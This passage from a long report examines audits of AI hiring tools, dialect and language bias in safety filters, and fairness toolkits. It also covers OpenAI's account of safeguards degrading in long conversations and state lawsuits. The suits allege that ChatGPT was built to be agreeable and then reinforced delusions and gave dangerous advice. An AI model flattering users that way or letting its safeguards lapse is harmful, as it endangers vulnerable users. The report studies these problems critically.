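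The exact ratios are less reliable. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89 per cent, but it was no higher than 9.45 per cent in any pay band, so many entries must have had no pay recorded. The significance tests also treat entries as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are if the same people appear repeatedly. The difference between a ratio of 0.786 and one of 0.829 matters little, because the 0.80 threshold has no standing in Spanish or EU law.

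According to the paper, 24 per cent of records lack the candidate's gender. But it also reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which leaves at most 17,000 of the 497,000 entries, or about 3 per cent, without a gender. The 24 per cent may refer to candidates' profiles instead of entries. If it refers to entries, the missing data could change every ratio in the first table.

Only 285 candidates were non-binary, and this number too probably counts entries rather than individual people. About 10 were shortlisted, compared with the 34 expected at the men's rate. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, unless most of the entries came from a handful of people. Galdón-Clavell adds that the agency forwarded none of the 285 to employers. However, it forwarded only about 0.5 per cent of Spanish candidates, which would amount to one or two of the 285, so zero is unsurprising.

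The data include nobody over 55, an age group that makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. Galdón-Clavell calls this structural exclusion but accepts that a rule for cleaning the data could have caused it. The cleaning rule seems more likely, because even a heavily biased search would include a few older people, and candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group.

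The audit mapped seven stages but did not measure them all. The dataset has no search words, filter settings, excluded profiles or analysts' reasons. The paper's firmest conclusion is that analysts can filter candidates by sex and age, and that the agency cannot find out whether they do. The gaps in the dataset support this conclusion, which does not rely on statistics.

Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, audits AI systems, and she used its method here as part of an EU research project. She recommends continuous monitoring supported by independent evaluators, a service that firms like hers could sell. Better monitoring makes sense for an agency that keeps so few records. But she found the change between 2017 and 2022 by comparing yearly rates, so her data support annual checks about as well as continuous ones.

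### Testing a tool whose workings are secret

TalentClue's vendor did not tell the agency or the auditor how the platform ranks profiles, or whether anyone had tested it for bias. Wright and colleagues describe a similar problem in New York. Employers there usually lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the vendor's system and training data, so the employers must answer for results they cannot explain.

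The agency could still enter pairs of invented profiles that are identical except for sex and check whether the same search returns both. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses a similar method on AI agents, with invented applicants whose names suggest different groups. If only the name differs and the decision changes, the name caused the change. Galdón-Clavell could not establish a cause this way for any of the gaps in Barcelona. Paired profiles would not reveal how analysts choose their search words, but the agency could record those words without the vendor's help.

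### Narrow audits and wide ones

A narrow audit is cheap, and a regulator can enforce it. The comptroller's staff could identify 17 potential breaches because the law lists what an employer must post. Judging whether an employer had examined its hiring process thoroughly enough would have been much harder. Standard ratios also let people compare tools. However, Gerchick and colleagues needed hundreds of hours to collect and combine the audits because the city keeps no central register and prescribes no common format.

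Wide audits require more records and more cooperation from the organisation, and their results are hard to compare across hiring processes. With 20 sectors, several age groups and three pay bands to examine, some gaps will appear by chance, and the auditor can choose which ones to emphasise.

The argument for a wide audit is that applicants experience the whole hiring process, and recruiters can undo a tool's even-handed selection, as the judge did in the invented court example. Even *AgentFairBench* treats a pass as necessary but not sufficient.

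Both kinds of audit depend on who the auditor is. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI auditing* that organisations often select and pay their contracted auditors, while outside auditors are more independent but struggle to get information. They found that only some audits lead to accountability. The Barcelona audit had both research funding and access to five years of records, an unusual combination that a law could not easily reproduce for every employer.

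A practical compromise would be to make employers count how many people from each group reach each stage of hiring, and publish one ratio per stage in a standard format. That would keep most of the advantages of a narrow audit and would probably have exposed Barcelona's shortlisting gap in 2017. Investigators could then look more widely for the cause of any low ratio.

### The EU's rules for hiring systems

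The European Union's AI Act regulates more than a hiring tool's results. It classes many AI systems used in employment as high-risk. Their providers, the companies that develop them, must manage risks, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and take steps to detect, prevent and correct bias. They must also put each system through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and monitor it after it goes on sale. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, have duties concerning their staff's competence and training.

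These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them for employment systems until 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) advises organisations to keep preparing, because the underlying duties have not changed. Systems already in use by the new date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency like Barcelona Activa might therefore have until then to bring an older system into line.

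The amending law acknowledges that deployers' actions can also cause bias. It lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. That removes one legal obstacle to auditing a whole hiring process, but the vendor and the deployer would still each hold only part of the information. In Barcelona, the vendor knows how TalentClue ranks people, and the agency knows who reached a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make access to documentation, test results and operational data a condition of the purchase contract.

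## Safety filters and safeguards in language models

Even when a vendor shares a test result, the result is only as reliable as the labels used to produce it. Developers of toxicity filters encountered this problem early. A toxicity filter is a classifier that scores how abusive a text is, so that a website can hide the text or a chatbot can decline to continue. Developers train it on posts that annotators have marked as offensive or harmless.

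### What annotators taught the filters

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that in several widely used collections of labelled posts, those with features of African American English tended to have high toxicity ratings. Models trained on these collections learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect or if its author identified as African American.

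An audit that treats the annotators' labels as correct will miss this, just as an audit of the invented office described earlier would miss its investigators' harshness. Measured against those labels, a filter that reproduced them exactly would have a false positive rate of zero for every group.

Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in. The original labels therefore partly reflected what annotators didn't know about the writer. This shows that developers can reduce the bias by changing the annotation instructions before training a model. It does not prove that the new labels were right, because an annotator could also become too lenient about real abuse.

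Annotators' labels depend on their views as well as their knowledge. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people rated the same 15 posts. More conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more toxic. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs also rated anti-Black posts as less toxic. A filter trained on their labels would therefore wrongly flag Black writers and fail to protect them from abuse. Better labels might not remove the whole problem, because a model can exaggerate a chance link between dialect and abuse even if every label is correct (*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, 2020).

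### Dialect tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since looked for better labels. For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), African American annotators fluent in African American English labelled the emotions in tweets that used the dialect heavily. SpanEmo, a popular emotion-detection model, had a false positive rate for anger of 25 per cent on General American English and 60 per cent on African American English. Emotion detection is a different task from safety filtering, but the error is similar, since the software wrongly classifies a way of speaking as hostility.

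In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 requests from standard American English into five other varieties of English, keeping the meaning the same.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless requests flagged | LatentGuard: harmful requests caught | OpenAI's moderation tool: harmful requests caught |
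|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T, an open-source filter, flagged harmless requests in Chicano English almost three times as often as the same requests in standard English. To check whether any unusual text would have this effect, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors until the requests differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The errors hardly changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, so something in the dialect caused the extra flags.

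The other two filters are harder to judge. LatentGuard caught a larger share of harmful requests in most dialects than in standard English. Kim and colleagues call this "over-flagging", but the filter is meant to catch harmful requests. OpenAI's tool caught slightly fewer harmful requests in dialect, but that gap matters less than the 70 per cent it missed in standard English, although the test may include some categories of harm that the tool is not meant to detect.

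When Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on standard English, its average accuracy was 95 per cent, but its accuracy for the worst-served group was 68 per cent. Training on equal numbers of examples from all six varieties of English removed the gap, and a training set with only 1 per cent dialect examples nearly did so. Results in real use would probably be worse than these laboratory results. A language model wrote the dialect requests for both training and testing, and no native speakers checked them. The harmless requests came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a separate safety benchmark, so the filter may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart.

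### The same filter in eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. The tests used hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a post that quotes abuse to condemn it. The table gives some results for Qwen3Guard-8B, a model built to screen requests to chatbots. The ranking score is the chance that the model rates a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives a comparable accuracy score for individual native speakers.

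| Language | Harmless flagged | Hate missed | Ranking score | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The model recognises little in romanised Hindi, including hate, so it flags few of Hindi speakers' harmless sentences. An auditor who looked only at false positives would wrongly conclude that it treats Hindi speakers best. Lowering the model's threshold would catch more hate, but it would also flag harmless sentences almost as fast, because the model's ranking score is close to chance.

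A larger version of Qwen3Guard scored better than the smallest one in most languages, but the gap between languages widened. The average ranking score in nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81, while the score in Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and the score in romanised Hindi stayed at 0.54.

Some gap between the best and worst languages would appear by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten languages all had a true error rate of 10 per cent, a test with 100 cases in each would still show an average gap of 9 points. The 55-point gap between English and Arabic is far too large to be due to chance. However, the harmless sentences were chosen to be difficult, so these false positive rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience. Also, none of the three guard models was built specifically to moderate hate speech.

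Native speakers do not always agree with a test's labels. Annotators labelled 55 per cent of the supposedly harmless French sentences hateful, so a filter marked wrong for flagging those sentences may still match the judgement of many French speakers.

Sabadin and colleagues think filters should detect what a message does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, rather than which words it contains. Two of them work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems of this kind, and they acknowledge that they have not tested whether such systems would work more evenly across languages. Their example still shows that a filter cannot judge some messages from the text alone. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming if an adult stranger sends it to a 13-year-old, but not if an older brother sends it while planning a surprise present.

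### Long conversations

Chatbots have the same problem when a user's earlier messages change the meaning of the latest one. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI described ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress in *Helping people when they need it most*. The company had trained the model to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to point people to a crisis line, and classifiers blocked replies that broke the rules. But OpenAI said these safeguards worked best in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might suggest a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

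A test that sends one message and grades one reply cannot detect a safeguard that weakens over a long conversation. Even a safeguard that did not weaken would be more likely to fail at least once in a longer conversation. If each reply had an independent 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would be about 10 per cent after 10 replies and 63 per cent after 100. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower these figures, but OpenAI says the risk per reply can also rise as a conversation goes on.

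The company also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that it was adjusting their thresholds. As with Amsterdam's welfare model, a lower threshold produces more false positives, in this case crisis messages sent to people who are not in crisis.

### What OpenAI changed and measured

In September 2025, OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch happens message by message and is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025).

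A larger update followed in October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the number of responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77 to 91 per cent in tests about suicide and from 50 to 97 per cent in tests about emotional dependence. OpenAI also reported over 95 per cent reliability in longer, more difficult conversations.

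The heise news article on the update, *ChatGPT*, points out that "reliable" here means that the model followed OpenAI's own rules. A cut of 65 to 80 per cent leaves 20 to 35 per cent of the earlier failures, which is a much smaller share of all responses. The article misreads this figure when it concludes that more than 20 per cent of all responses still fall short. In the suicide tests, 9 per cent of responses still fell short.

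OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) that it had begun to simulate extended conversations in its tests. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), it introduced safety summaries, which are short, model-written notes about signs of danger in a user's earlier chats. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In long conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 50 per cent when the subject was suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent when it was harming others. Across several separate conversations, the improvements were 39 and 52 per cent respectively.

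OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, but the 50 per cent figure limits how high the earlier rate could have been. If the share of safe responses grew by half, it was at most 67 per cent beforehand, because the new share cannot exceed 100 per cent. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the earlier share was at most 50 per cent. Either reading seems hard to reconcile with reliability above 95 per cent in longer conversations seven months before. The most likely explanation is that the tests differed. The later ones used especially difficult cases in which the danger became clear only gradually, and users would then have learned little about such cases from the earlier figure.

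These changes seem to be progress on the weakness that OpenAI described, but the evidence comes from the company's own simulated conversations. The summaries give the software more context for interpreting an ambiguous message, but they require the company to analyse more of what people tell a chatbot in private. A mistake in a summary could also affect later chats. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

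### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The claims rest on state consumer protection laws (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private suits are under way.

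These are allegations, and none of the reports describes a court ruling on them. OpenAI's August 2025 statement shows that the company knew its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, but not that this weakness harmed any particular person. A court would need the full conversation and evidence of other events in the person's life to establish that. Part of the states' case concerns what OpenAI told the public, so a judgment might decide whether those statements were misleading without determining how often the safeguards fail.

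If the states are right about the design, better crisis detection would only partly fix the problem. A safeguard can interrupt a dangerous conversation, but it doesn't remove any commercial reason a company may have to make the chatbot agreeable. OpenAI says it does not aim to hold people's attention. Its internal documents could help a court test both accounts.

### Voting answers and the developer interface

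It can also be hard to tell which system a test has examined. In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit asks a chatbot about voting rules through the developer interface, which programmers use to connect the model to their own software. It finds many of the answers wrong. The company objects that some safeguards may not work there, and the nonprofit replies that it got similar results on the public website.

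The company's objection would be reasonable in principle, since a model without its usual safeguards is a different product from the one most voters would use. But if the web version had those safeguards and did about as badly, they did little to improve its answers to these questions. The two sides could settle this by putting the same questions to both versions on the same day and publishing the answers. Results from the developer interface would still matter to any company that used it to build a voting guide.

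### Harm without a broken component

System safety engineers have long studied accidents in aircraft, reactors and other complex systems. They start with the losses they want to prevent and look for hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is the ranking score used in the language tests above). Their main claim is that people can come to harm even when every component meets its specification, because the components can interact in dangerous ways.

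In one of their cases, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence for its use in the new 737 MAX-8 airliner. But the airliner differed in important ways that pilots had not been told about, and a series of fatal crashes followed. They also cite Chernobyl, where they say investigators found no specific component failure. This example is less convincing because, by their own account, the Soviet nuclear industry had ignored design flaws, and a component can meet a bad specification and still be the problem.

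In a hypothetical case, a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot more and to friends less over several months, even though every component of the chatbot has passed its test. The model answers each message politely and within the rules, the crisis classifier fires at the right threshold, and the memory feature recalls personal details correctly. The product team meets its target for returning users. None of the teams responsible for these components was asked to check whether users were talking to their friends less.

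In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that people confuse safety with reliability. A reliable face recognition system can do great harm if an official uses it to persecute a minority. An unreliable weather forecast need not endanger an aircraft, because crews get new measurements in flight and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that a system's safety can be judged only in a particular setting, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

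Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most defences against deliberate misuse belong where the harm would occur, for example in email scanners. An email that tells someone to open an attachment before a deadline may be ordinary office business or attempted fraud, depending on the attachment, which the model drafting the email never receives. A model that refused every such request would also refuse honest ones.

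Kroll and colleagues' most practical proposal is based on the "error budget", a limit that companies running large websites often set on downtime. Once a service exceeds the limit, engineers can delay new features, and executives who overrule them must explain why afterwards. A chatbot company could set a similar limit on unsafe replies in long test conversations. Importantly, executives would agree to the limit before they knew which launch it would delay. At NASA, according to Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch, engineers' warnings had no comparable force.

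Kroll and colleagues judge technical remedies more strictly than organisational ones. They call some current auditing and documentation practices "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". But they acknowledge that the link between diverse teams and safety needs more study, and that appointing a devil's advocate has had limited effects in experiments. Companies also need evidence that the organisational measures work.

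### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turn the argument into a plan for testing. They propose three layers:

1. Capability evaluation tests the technical parts alone. For misinformation, it asks how often a model produces false statements.
2. Human interaction evaluation studies people using the system, including whether they believe the false statements.
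3. Systemic impact evaluation looks for effects on society and institutions, such as a loss of trust in the news media.

OpenAI's published figures on distress, including those from simulated long conversations, belong to the first layer. At the second layer, researchers would study whether people who receive a crisis message call the hotline, ignore the message or stop confiding in anyone. At the third, they might ask whether crisis services can handle the extra calls and whether people turn to chatbots instead of friends or doctors. Such studies are slow and raise serious privacy questions. A company cannot ethically withhold safeguards from people in danger to create a comparison group, but it could compare two reasonable versions of a crisis message.

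*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) shows how far research is from covering all three layers. The paper collects 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 academic papers. Some measures examine more than one component, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Component examined | Share of measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 25.4% |
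| Data or input | 16.2% |

Few measures cover a full system, and most of those concern sustainability, such as total energy use. Only 26.9 per cent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so a developer can calculate a number without having any basis for judging whether it is acceptable. Rismani and colleagues found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced.

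The measures may still be useful despite that last finding, since a link may exist that nobody has studied. The collection is a poor guide to current chatbot tests because the main search ended in August 2023 and nearly half of the measures concern fairness.

### The case for protecting the model itself

Some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which depends on a particular use, from "upstream" safety, which concerns the model more generally. Engineers need to know about the roads, speed limits and weather to judge whether a self-driving car is safe, but a developer can decide without studying a school or office that a chatbot should not explain how to make a bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions of this kind, including sexual images of children.

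They did not extend the exception to biological weapons, arguing that the information was already easy to find and that the laboratory work was the hard part. It is fair to ask how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, but the answer depends on the model. Models have become far more capable since the essay was written in 2024, so its conclusion about biological weapons needs new evidence.

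Developers also cannot observe every use. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and no research team could study all the homes, schools and workplaces where they use it. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer may have no record of its use. Critics cite this lack of context as the reason a model cannot judge a request. It is also a reason to build some protection into the model, because the developer cannot rely on anyone else to add it later.

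Model-level measures also scale. If one in 10,000 of those 900 million users talks about suicide in a given week and receives one important reply, that makes 90,000 replies. Raising the share of acceptable replies from 77 to 91 per cent, the figures from OpenAI's October tests, would mean about 12,600 more acceptable ones each week. Few local programmes could reach so many people so quickly. But mistakes scale too, and a filter that misses most hate in romanised Hindi will do so on every website that installs it.

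Testing components separately can also show where a fault lies. Kim and colleagues ran the image generator without its filters and found that dialect made little difference to how harmful its pictures were, so they could trace the bias to the software that processed the text. Observing disappointed users would have revealed that something was wrong, but probably not which part to retrain.

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and that developers have to work out which is which. The critics' proposals are closer to this view than their slogans are. Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing and training models is useful, and Kroll and colleagues call checks on components necessary but insufficient.

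The evidence supports that position more than it supports Dobbe's oxymoron. It also suggests that companies should limit their claims. Good results on scripted conversations show that a model usually responds well to those conversations, but a company that calls its chatbot safe for distressed teenagers needs evidence about the distressed teenagers who use it.

### Risks from future systems

Kroll and colleagues refuse to ask what dangers AI poses by itself or what "hypothetical future inventions" might bring, particularly where those questions distract from risks in real systems. They also think that people who worry about existential risk have settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignored other fields.

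This argument is partly persuasive. A model that could evade human control would be most dangerous if somebody had given it access to important computers and nobody had the authority to shut it down. Describing the risk as coming "from AI" can hide those decisions and the people who make them. But this is a reason to study managers, customers and regulators along with future systems, not to ignore future systems.

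The dismissal also conflicts with Kroll and colleagues' own advice. They recommend premortems, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and works out why. They also want companies to rehearse disasters before launch and employ people who focus on the worst case. A team that does this for a model due next year is studying a hypothetical future invention. They also complain that safety rules often come only after a disaster, which is a poor way to learn about irreversible harm.

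The claim about distraction could be true, but its proponents offer little evidence for it. Many of the measures they want would help with both present and future risks, including protection for employees who raise concerns and real power to delay a launch. The boundary between the two kinds of risk also moves quickly. Allegations about AI agents that hack had reached the courts by October 2026, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

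Unlike accident reports, predictions about future AI can't yet be checked against what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest making them more testable by using red teaming as an early warning of what the newest models allow an attacker to do. If a model can carry out most steps of a cyberattack in a controlled test, the people who defend hospitals and banks need to know before attackers have the same ability.

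## Fairness toolkits and ethics staff inside technology companies

A test can improve a product only if somebody in the company runs it, understands the result and can get the product changed. Since the late 2010s, researchers have interviewed and observed the people expected to do this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies published up to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns.

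### What Fairlearn asks for and returns

Fairlearn, an open-source package, grew out of a project at Microsoft Research. The user supplies each person's true outcome, predicted outcome and group, and chooses which metrics to calculate. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* works through an example with 18 invented people. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model selects.

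| Group | People | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| b | 6 | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| c | 8 | 50% | 40% | 67% |

Fairlearn also summarises the gaps between groups, and here the lowest selection rate divided by the highest is 0.67. The false positive rates of groups a and b differ by 100 percentage points, the largest possible gap, but it is calculated from only three people. Group a has two people without the outcome, both wrongly selected, and group b has one, correctly left out. The documentation advises users to display group sizes so that they can spot random noise, but sizes of 4 and 6 do not show how few people were used to calculate the false positive rates.

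The user has to decide which groups to compare, which metric suits the decision and how large a gap is acceptable. For speech recognition, regional dialect may matter as much as sex. For face recognition, the user may have to divide skin tone into bands, and a badly chosen band can hide a problem. Comparing each group with the overall selection rate instead of with the other groups also changes the result, raising the lowest ratio from 0.67 to 0.74. According to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*, the package also cannot automatically recommend a remedy.

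Fairlearn's developers are open about these limits. Microsoft's *Fairlearn whitepaper* (2020) states that no software tool will "solve" fairness in all AI systems, and the Fairlearn user guide explains all five of Selbst and colleagues' traps, though users in a hurry may not have read it.

### Eleven developers and a tutoring model

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 people try Fairlearn and a similar IBM package, AI Fairness 360, for the first time. All had encountered fairness problems at work. Each built a model to help teachers decide which Portuguese secondary school students needed tutoring, then looked for unfairness in it while thinking aloud.

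Nine of them assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether other features might act as proxies. If a team deletes sex from its records, it can no longer compare errors by sex.

The toolkits also influenced what some participants tried to predict. Seven began with models that predicted a number, and five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. A yes-or-no label treats a student just below the cutoff the same as one far below it, although a school with few tutoring places may need to know who is furthest behind. Most participants then copied code from the examples, and only one tried to reason through the implications of a metric or sensitive feature.

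The one-hour session may have encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would work the same way in their jobs. In an accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest solution. Several participants also knew they lacked some of the necessary knowledge and wanted to discuss their analysis with experts in education or law, which a software package cannot arrange.

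According to the 2026 review, many practitioners had never heard of fairness toolkits before 2022, but later studies describe people using and adapting them. The review reports that Voria and colleagues found fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where employers supported it. *From Expectation to Habit* (2024) also examines why people adopt toolkits.

Practitioners' understanding of fairness metrics has improved less. In 2025, interviewers still met practitioners who wanted to use toolkits but did not understand the differences between common metrics. The review also cites a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues in which many practitioners ran every available metric without understanding them, then tried to justify their models with the ones they chose. AI Fairness 360 offered more than 70 metrics in 2022, so someone who runs them all has a good chance of finding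 a reassuring result.

### Missing data about the people affected

Fairlearn requires data on each person's demographic group, which companies often don't have. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at 10 large companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. Of the survey respondents asked about tools for auditing without individual demographic data, 70 per cent said such tools would be at least very useful.

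Companies that make software for American schools usually cannot collect pupils' race or sex because of privacy law or school policy. They may know the demographic make-up of a whole school, but one interviewee pointed out that only the gifted or remedial pupils might use the product. If half of a school's pupils are Black but only a tenth of its gifted class is, the school-wide figure poorly describes the users of a product used only in that class.

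A team working on automated hiring lacked data on applicants' sex and ethnicity, so it built a "SETHtimator" to guess both from names and internet addresses. The team decided against using it because it was buggy. Even a working version would have needed its own audit, since it might guess more accurately for some groups than for others and so create or hide a gap between them.

Some teams see no need to test for fairness until customers complain. An engineer told Holstein and colleagues that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Relying on complaints misses people who stop using a product without complaining, and those who never learn that software affected a decision about them.

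### Launch dates and rewards

Responsible AI staff often work within schedules and budgets set by the teams building the product. More than 120 of the studies in the 2026 review mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Interviewees in studies from 2024 and 2025 still said lack of time limited them to superficial tests.

A deadline also affects which remedies are possible. In a survey by Holstein and colleagues, 73 per cent of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem said they had collected more training data. One developer said it could take two weeks to find out whether the extra data was enough. A team that discovers a gap a week before launch can change a threshold or block certain outputs, but it probably can't collect and test a new set of recordings. Several teams made small local fixes, some of which caused new unfairness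 by censoring outputs that certain users needed.

Rewards also matter. In the same survey, 21 per cent of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, while 36 per cent said their team gave it none. These figures are old, and Holstein and colleagues recruited some interviewees from teams whose products had attracted bad publicity. This probably made the interviewees more motivated than average, so indifference does not easily explain their difficulties. The later studies have a different bias because people who do responsible AI work may think it deserves more money, as staff in most departments do about their own work. But people have made this complaint at many companies over many years, and some firms have responded by making documentation part of staff performance targets.

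### Products assembled from several suppliers

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies supply parts of one product. Suppose a bank buys a customer-service chatbot from a software firm, which built it on another company's language model. The model's developer knows how it was trained but may never see the bank's customers. The software firm holds the conversations but can't inspect the training data. The bank receives the complaints but has access to neither the conversations nor the training data. Cobbe and colleagues (2023), as quoted in the review, call this limited view an "accountability horizon".

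Each company lacks something needed for a full test. Getting employees to care more about fairness would not solve this, because another organisation holds the missing data. The customer would have to secure access to the data in the contract, as Barcelona's employment agency could have done with its recruitment platform.

The older toolkits are also poorly suited to language models. Fairlearn's developers said in 2026 that they had not yet looked at using it on text or images, although its metrics can compare the results of any classifier. Somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is insulting, manipulative or false before Fairlearn can count it. Practitioners in the reviewed studies wanted tools that assess whole conversations. Researchers have begun to build more suitable tools. For example, Wang and colleagues designed Farsight with 10 practitioners to help people identify possible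 harms while writing a prototype.

Most of the 161 studies concern older predictive systems, and the review calls for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Deadlines and divided responsibility plausibly matter at these companies too, perhaps more, but interviews about credit models and recommendation software cannot show how much.

### Persuasion without authority

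Most tools for ethics work are designed as if a developer or designer who spots a problem can change the product. Wong (2025) questions this in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* with the case of Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. She told Wong in 2018 that she and some co-workers had learned a client was involved in harming migrant families at borders. She and one co-worker drafted a letter objecting to helping the client. Her immediate manager was supportive, but a senior executive told them, in effect, to do their jobs. The company then hired an outside contractor to do the work.

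Francine had identified and raised the problem, which is what an ethics tool is supposed to help people do. But she objected to the customer, and a fairness toolkit could not have settled that objection. Executives were also understandably worried about letting every employee refuse work on personal grounds. The case is better evidence about who had authority than about whether Francine was right, because her employer could accept her refusal to take part without reconsidering the contract.

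Staff without authority have to persuade someone who has it. Many of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed worked on fairness on their own initiative and wanted evidence that would convince their coworkers. A manager of a translation product said that having a hundred examples of a problem would make it much easier to get it fixed. In Deng and colleagues' 2022 survey, 22 of 24 respondents said demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. Fairness work that depends on one employee persuading others can stop when that employee leaves.

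Outside pressure can help because it changes what managers want. Practitioners in the reviewed studies often cited privacy law or the EU's AI Act to win support, and some found that work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers asked for it. But managers may then fund only what a customer or regulator checks. Legally required bias audits have the same limitation.

### Numbers and lived experience

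A complaint backed by numbers may be taken more seriously than one based on experience. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Widder interviewed 75 researchers, developers, activists and other technologists between 2021 and 2023. Many saw ethics questionnaires as a chore that kept them from building systems. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, learned how to complete the release paperwork for one product and was then told to do it every time.

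Another engineer objected that two people might give different answers when filling in a model card, a short document describing a model's purpose, tests and limits. His team was building software to complete much of the card automatically, and he wondered whether a person was needed. Automation would make the test results more consistent, but disagreement about how people will use a model can be useful information, and a single automatic answer would hide it.

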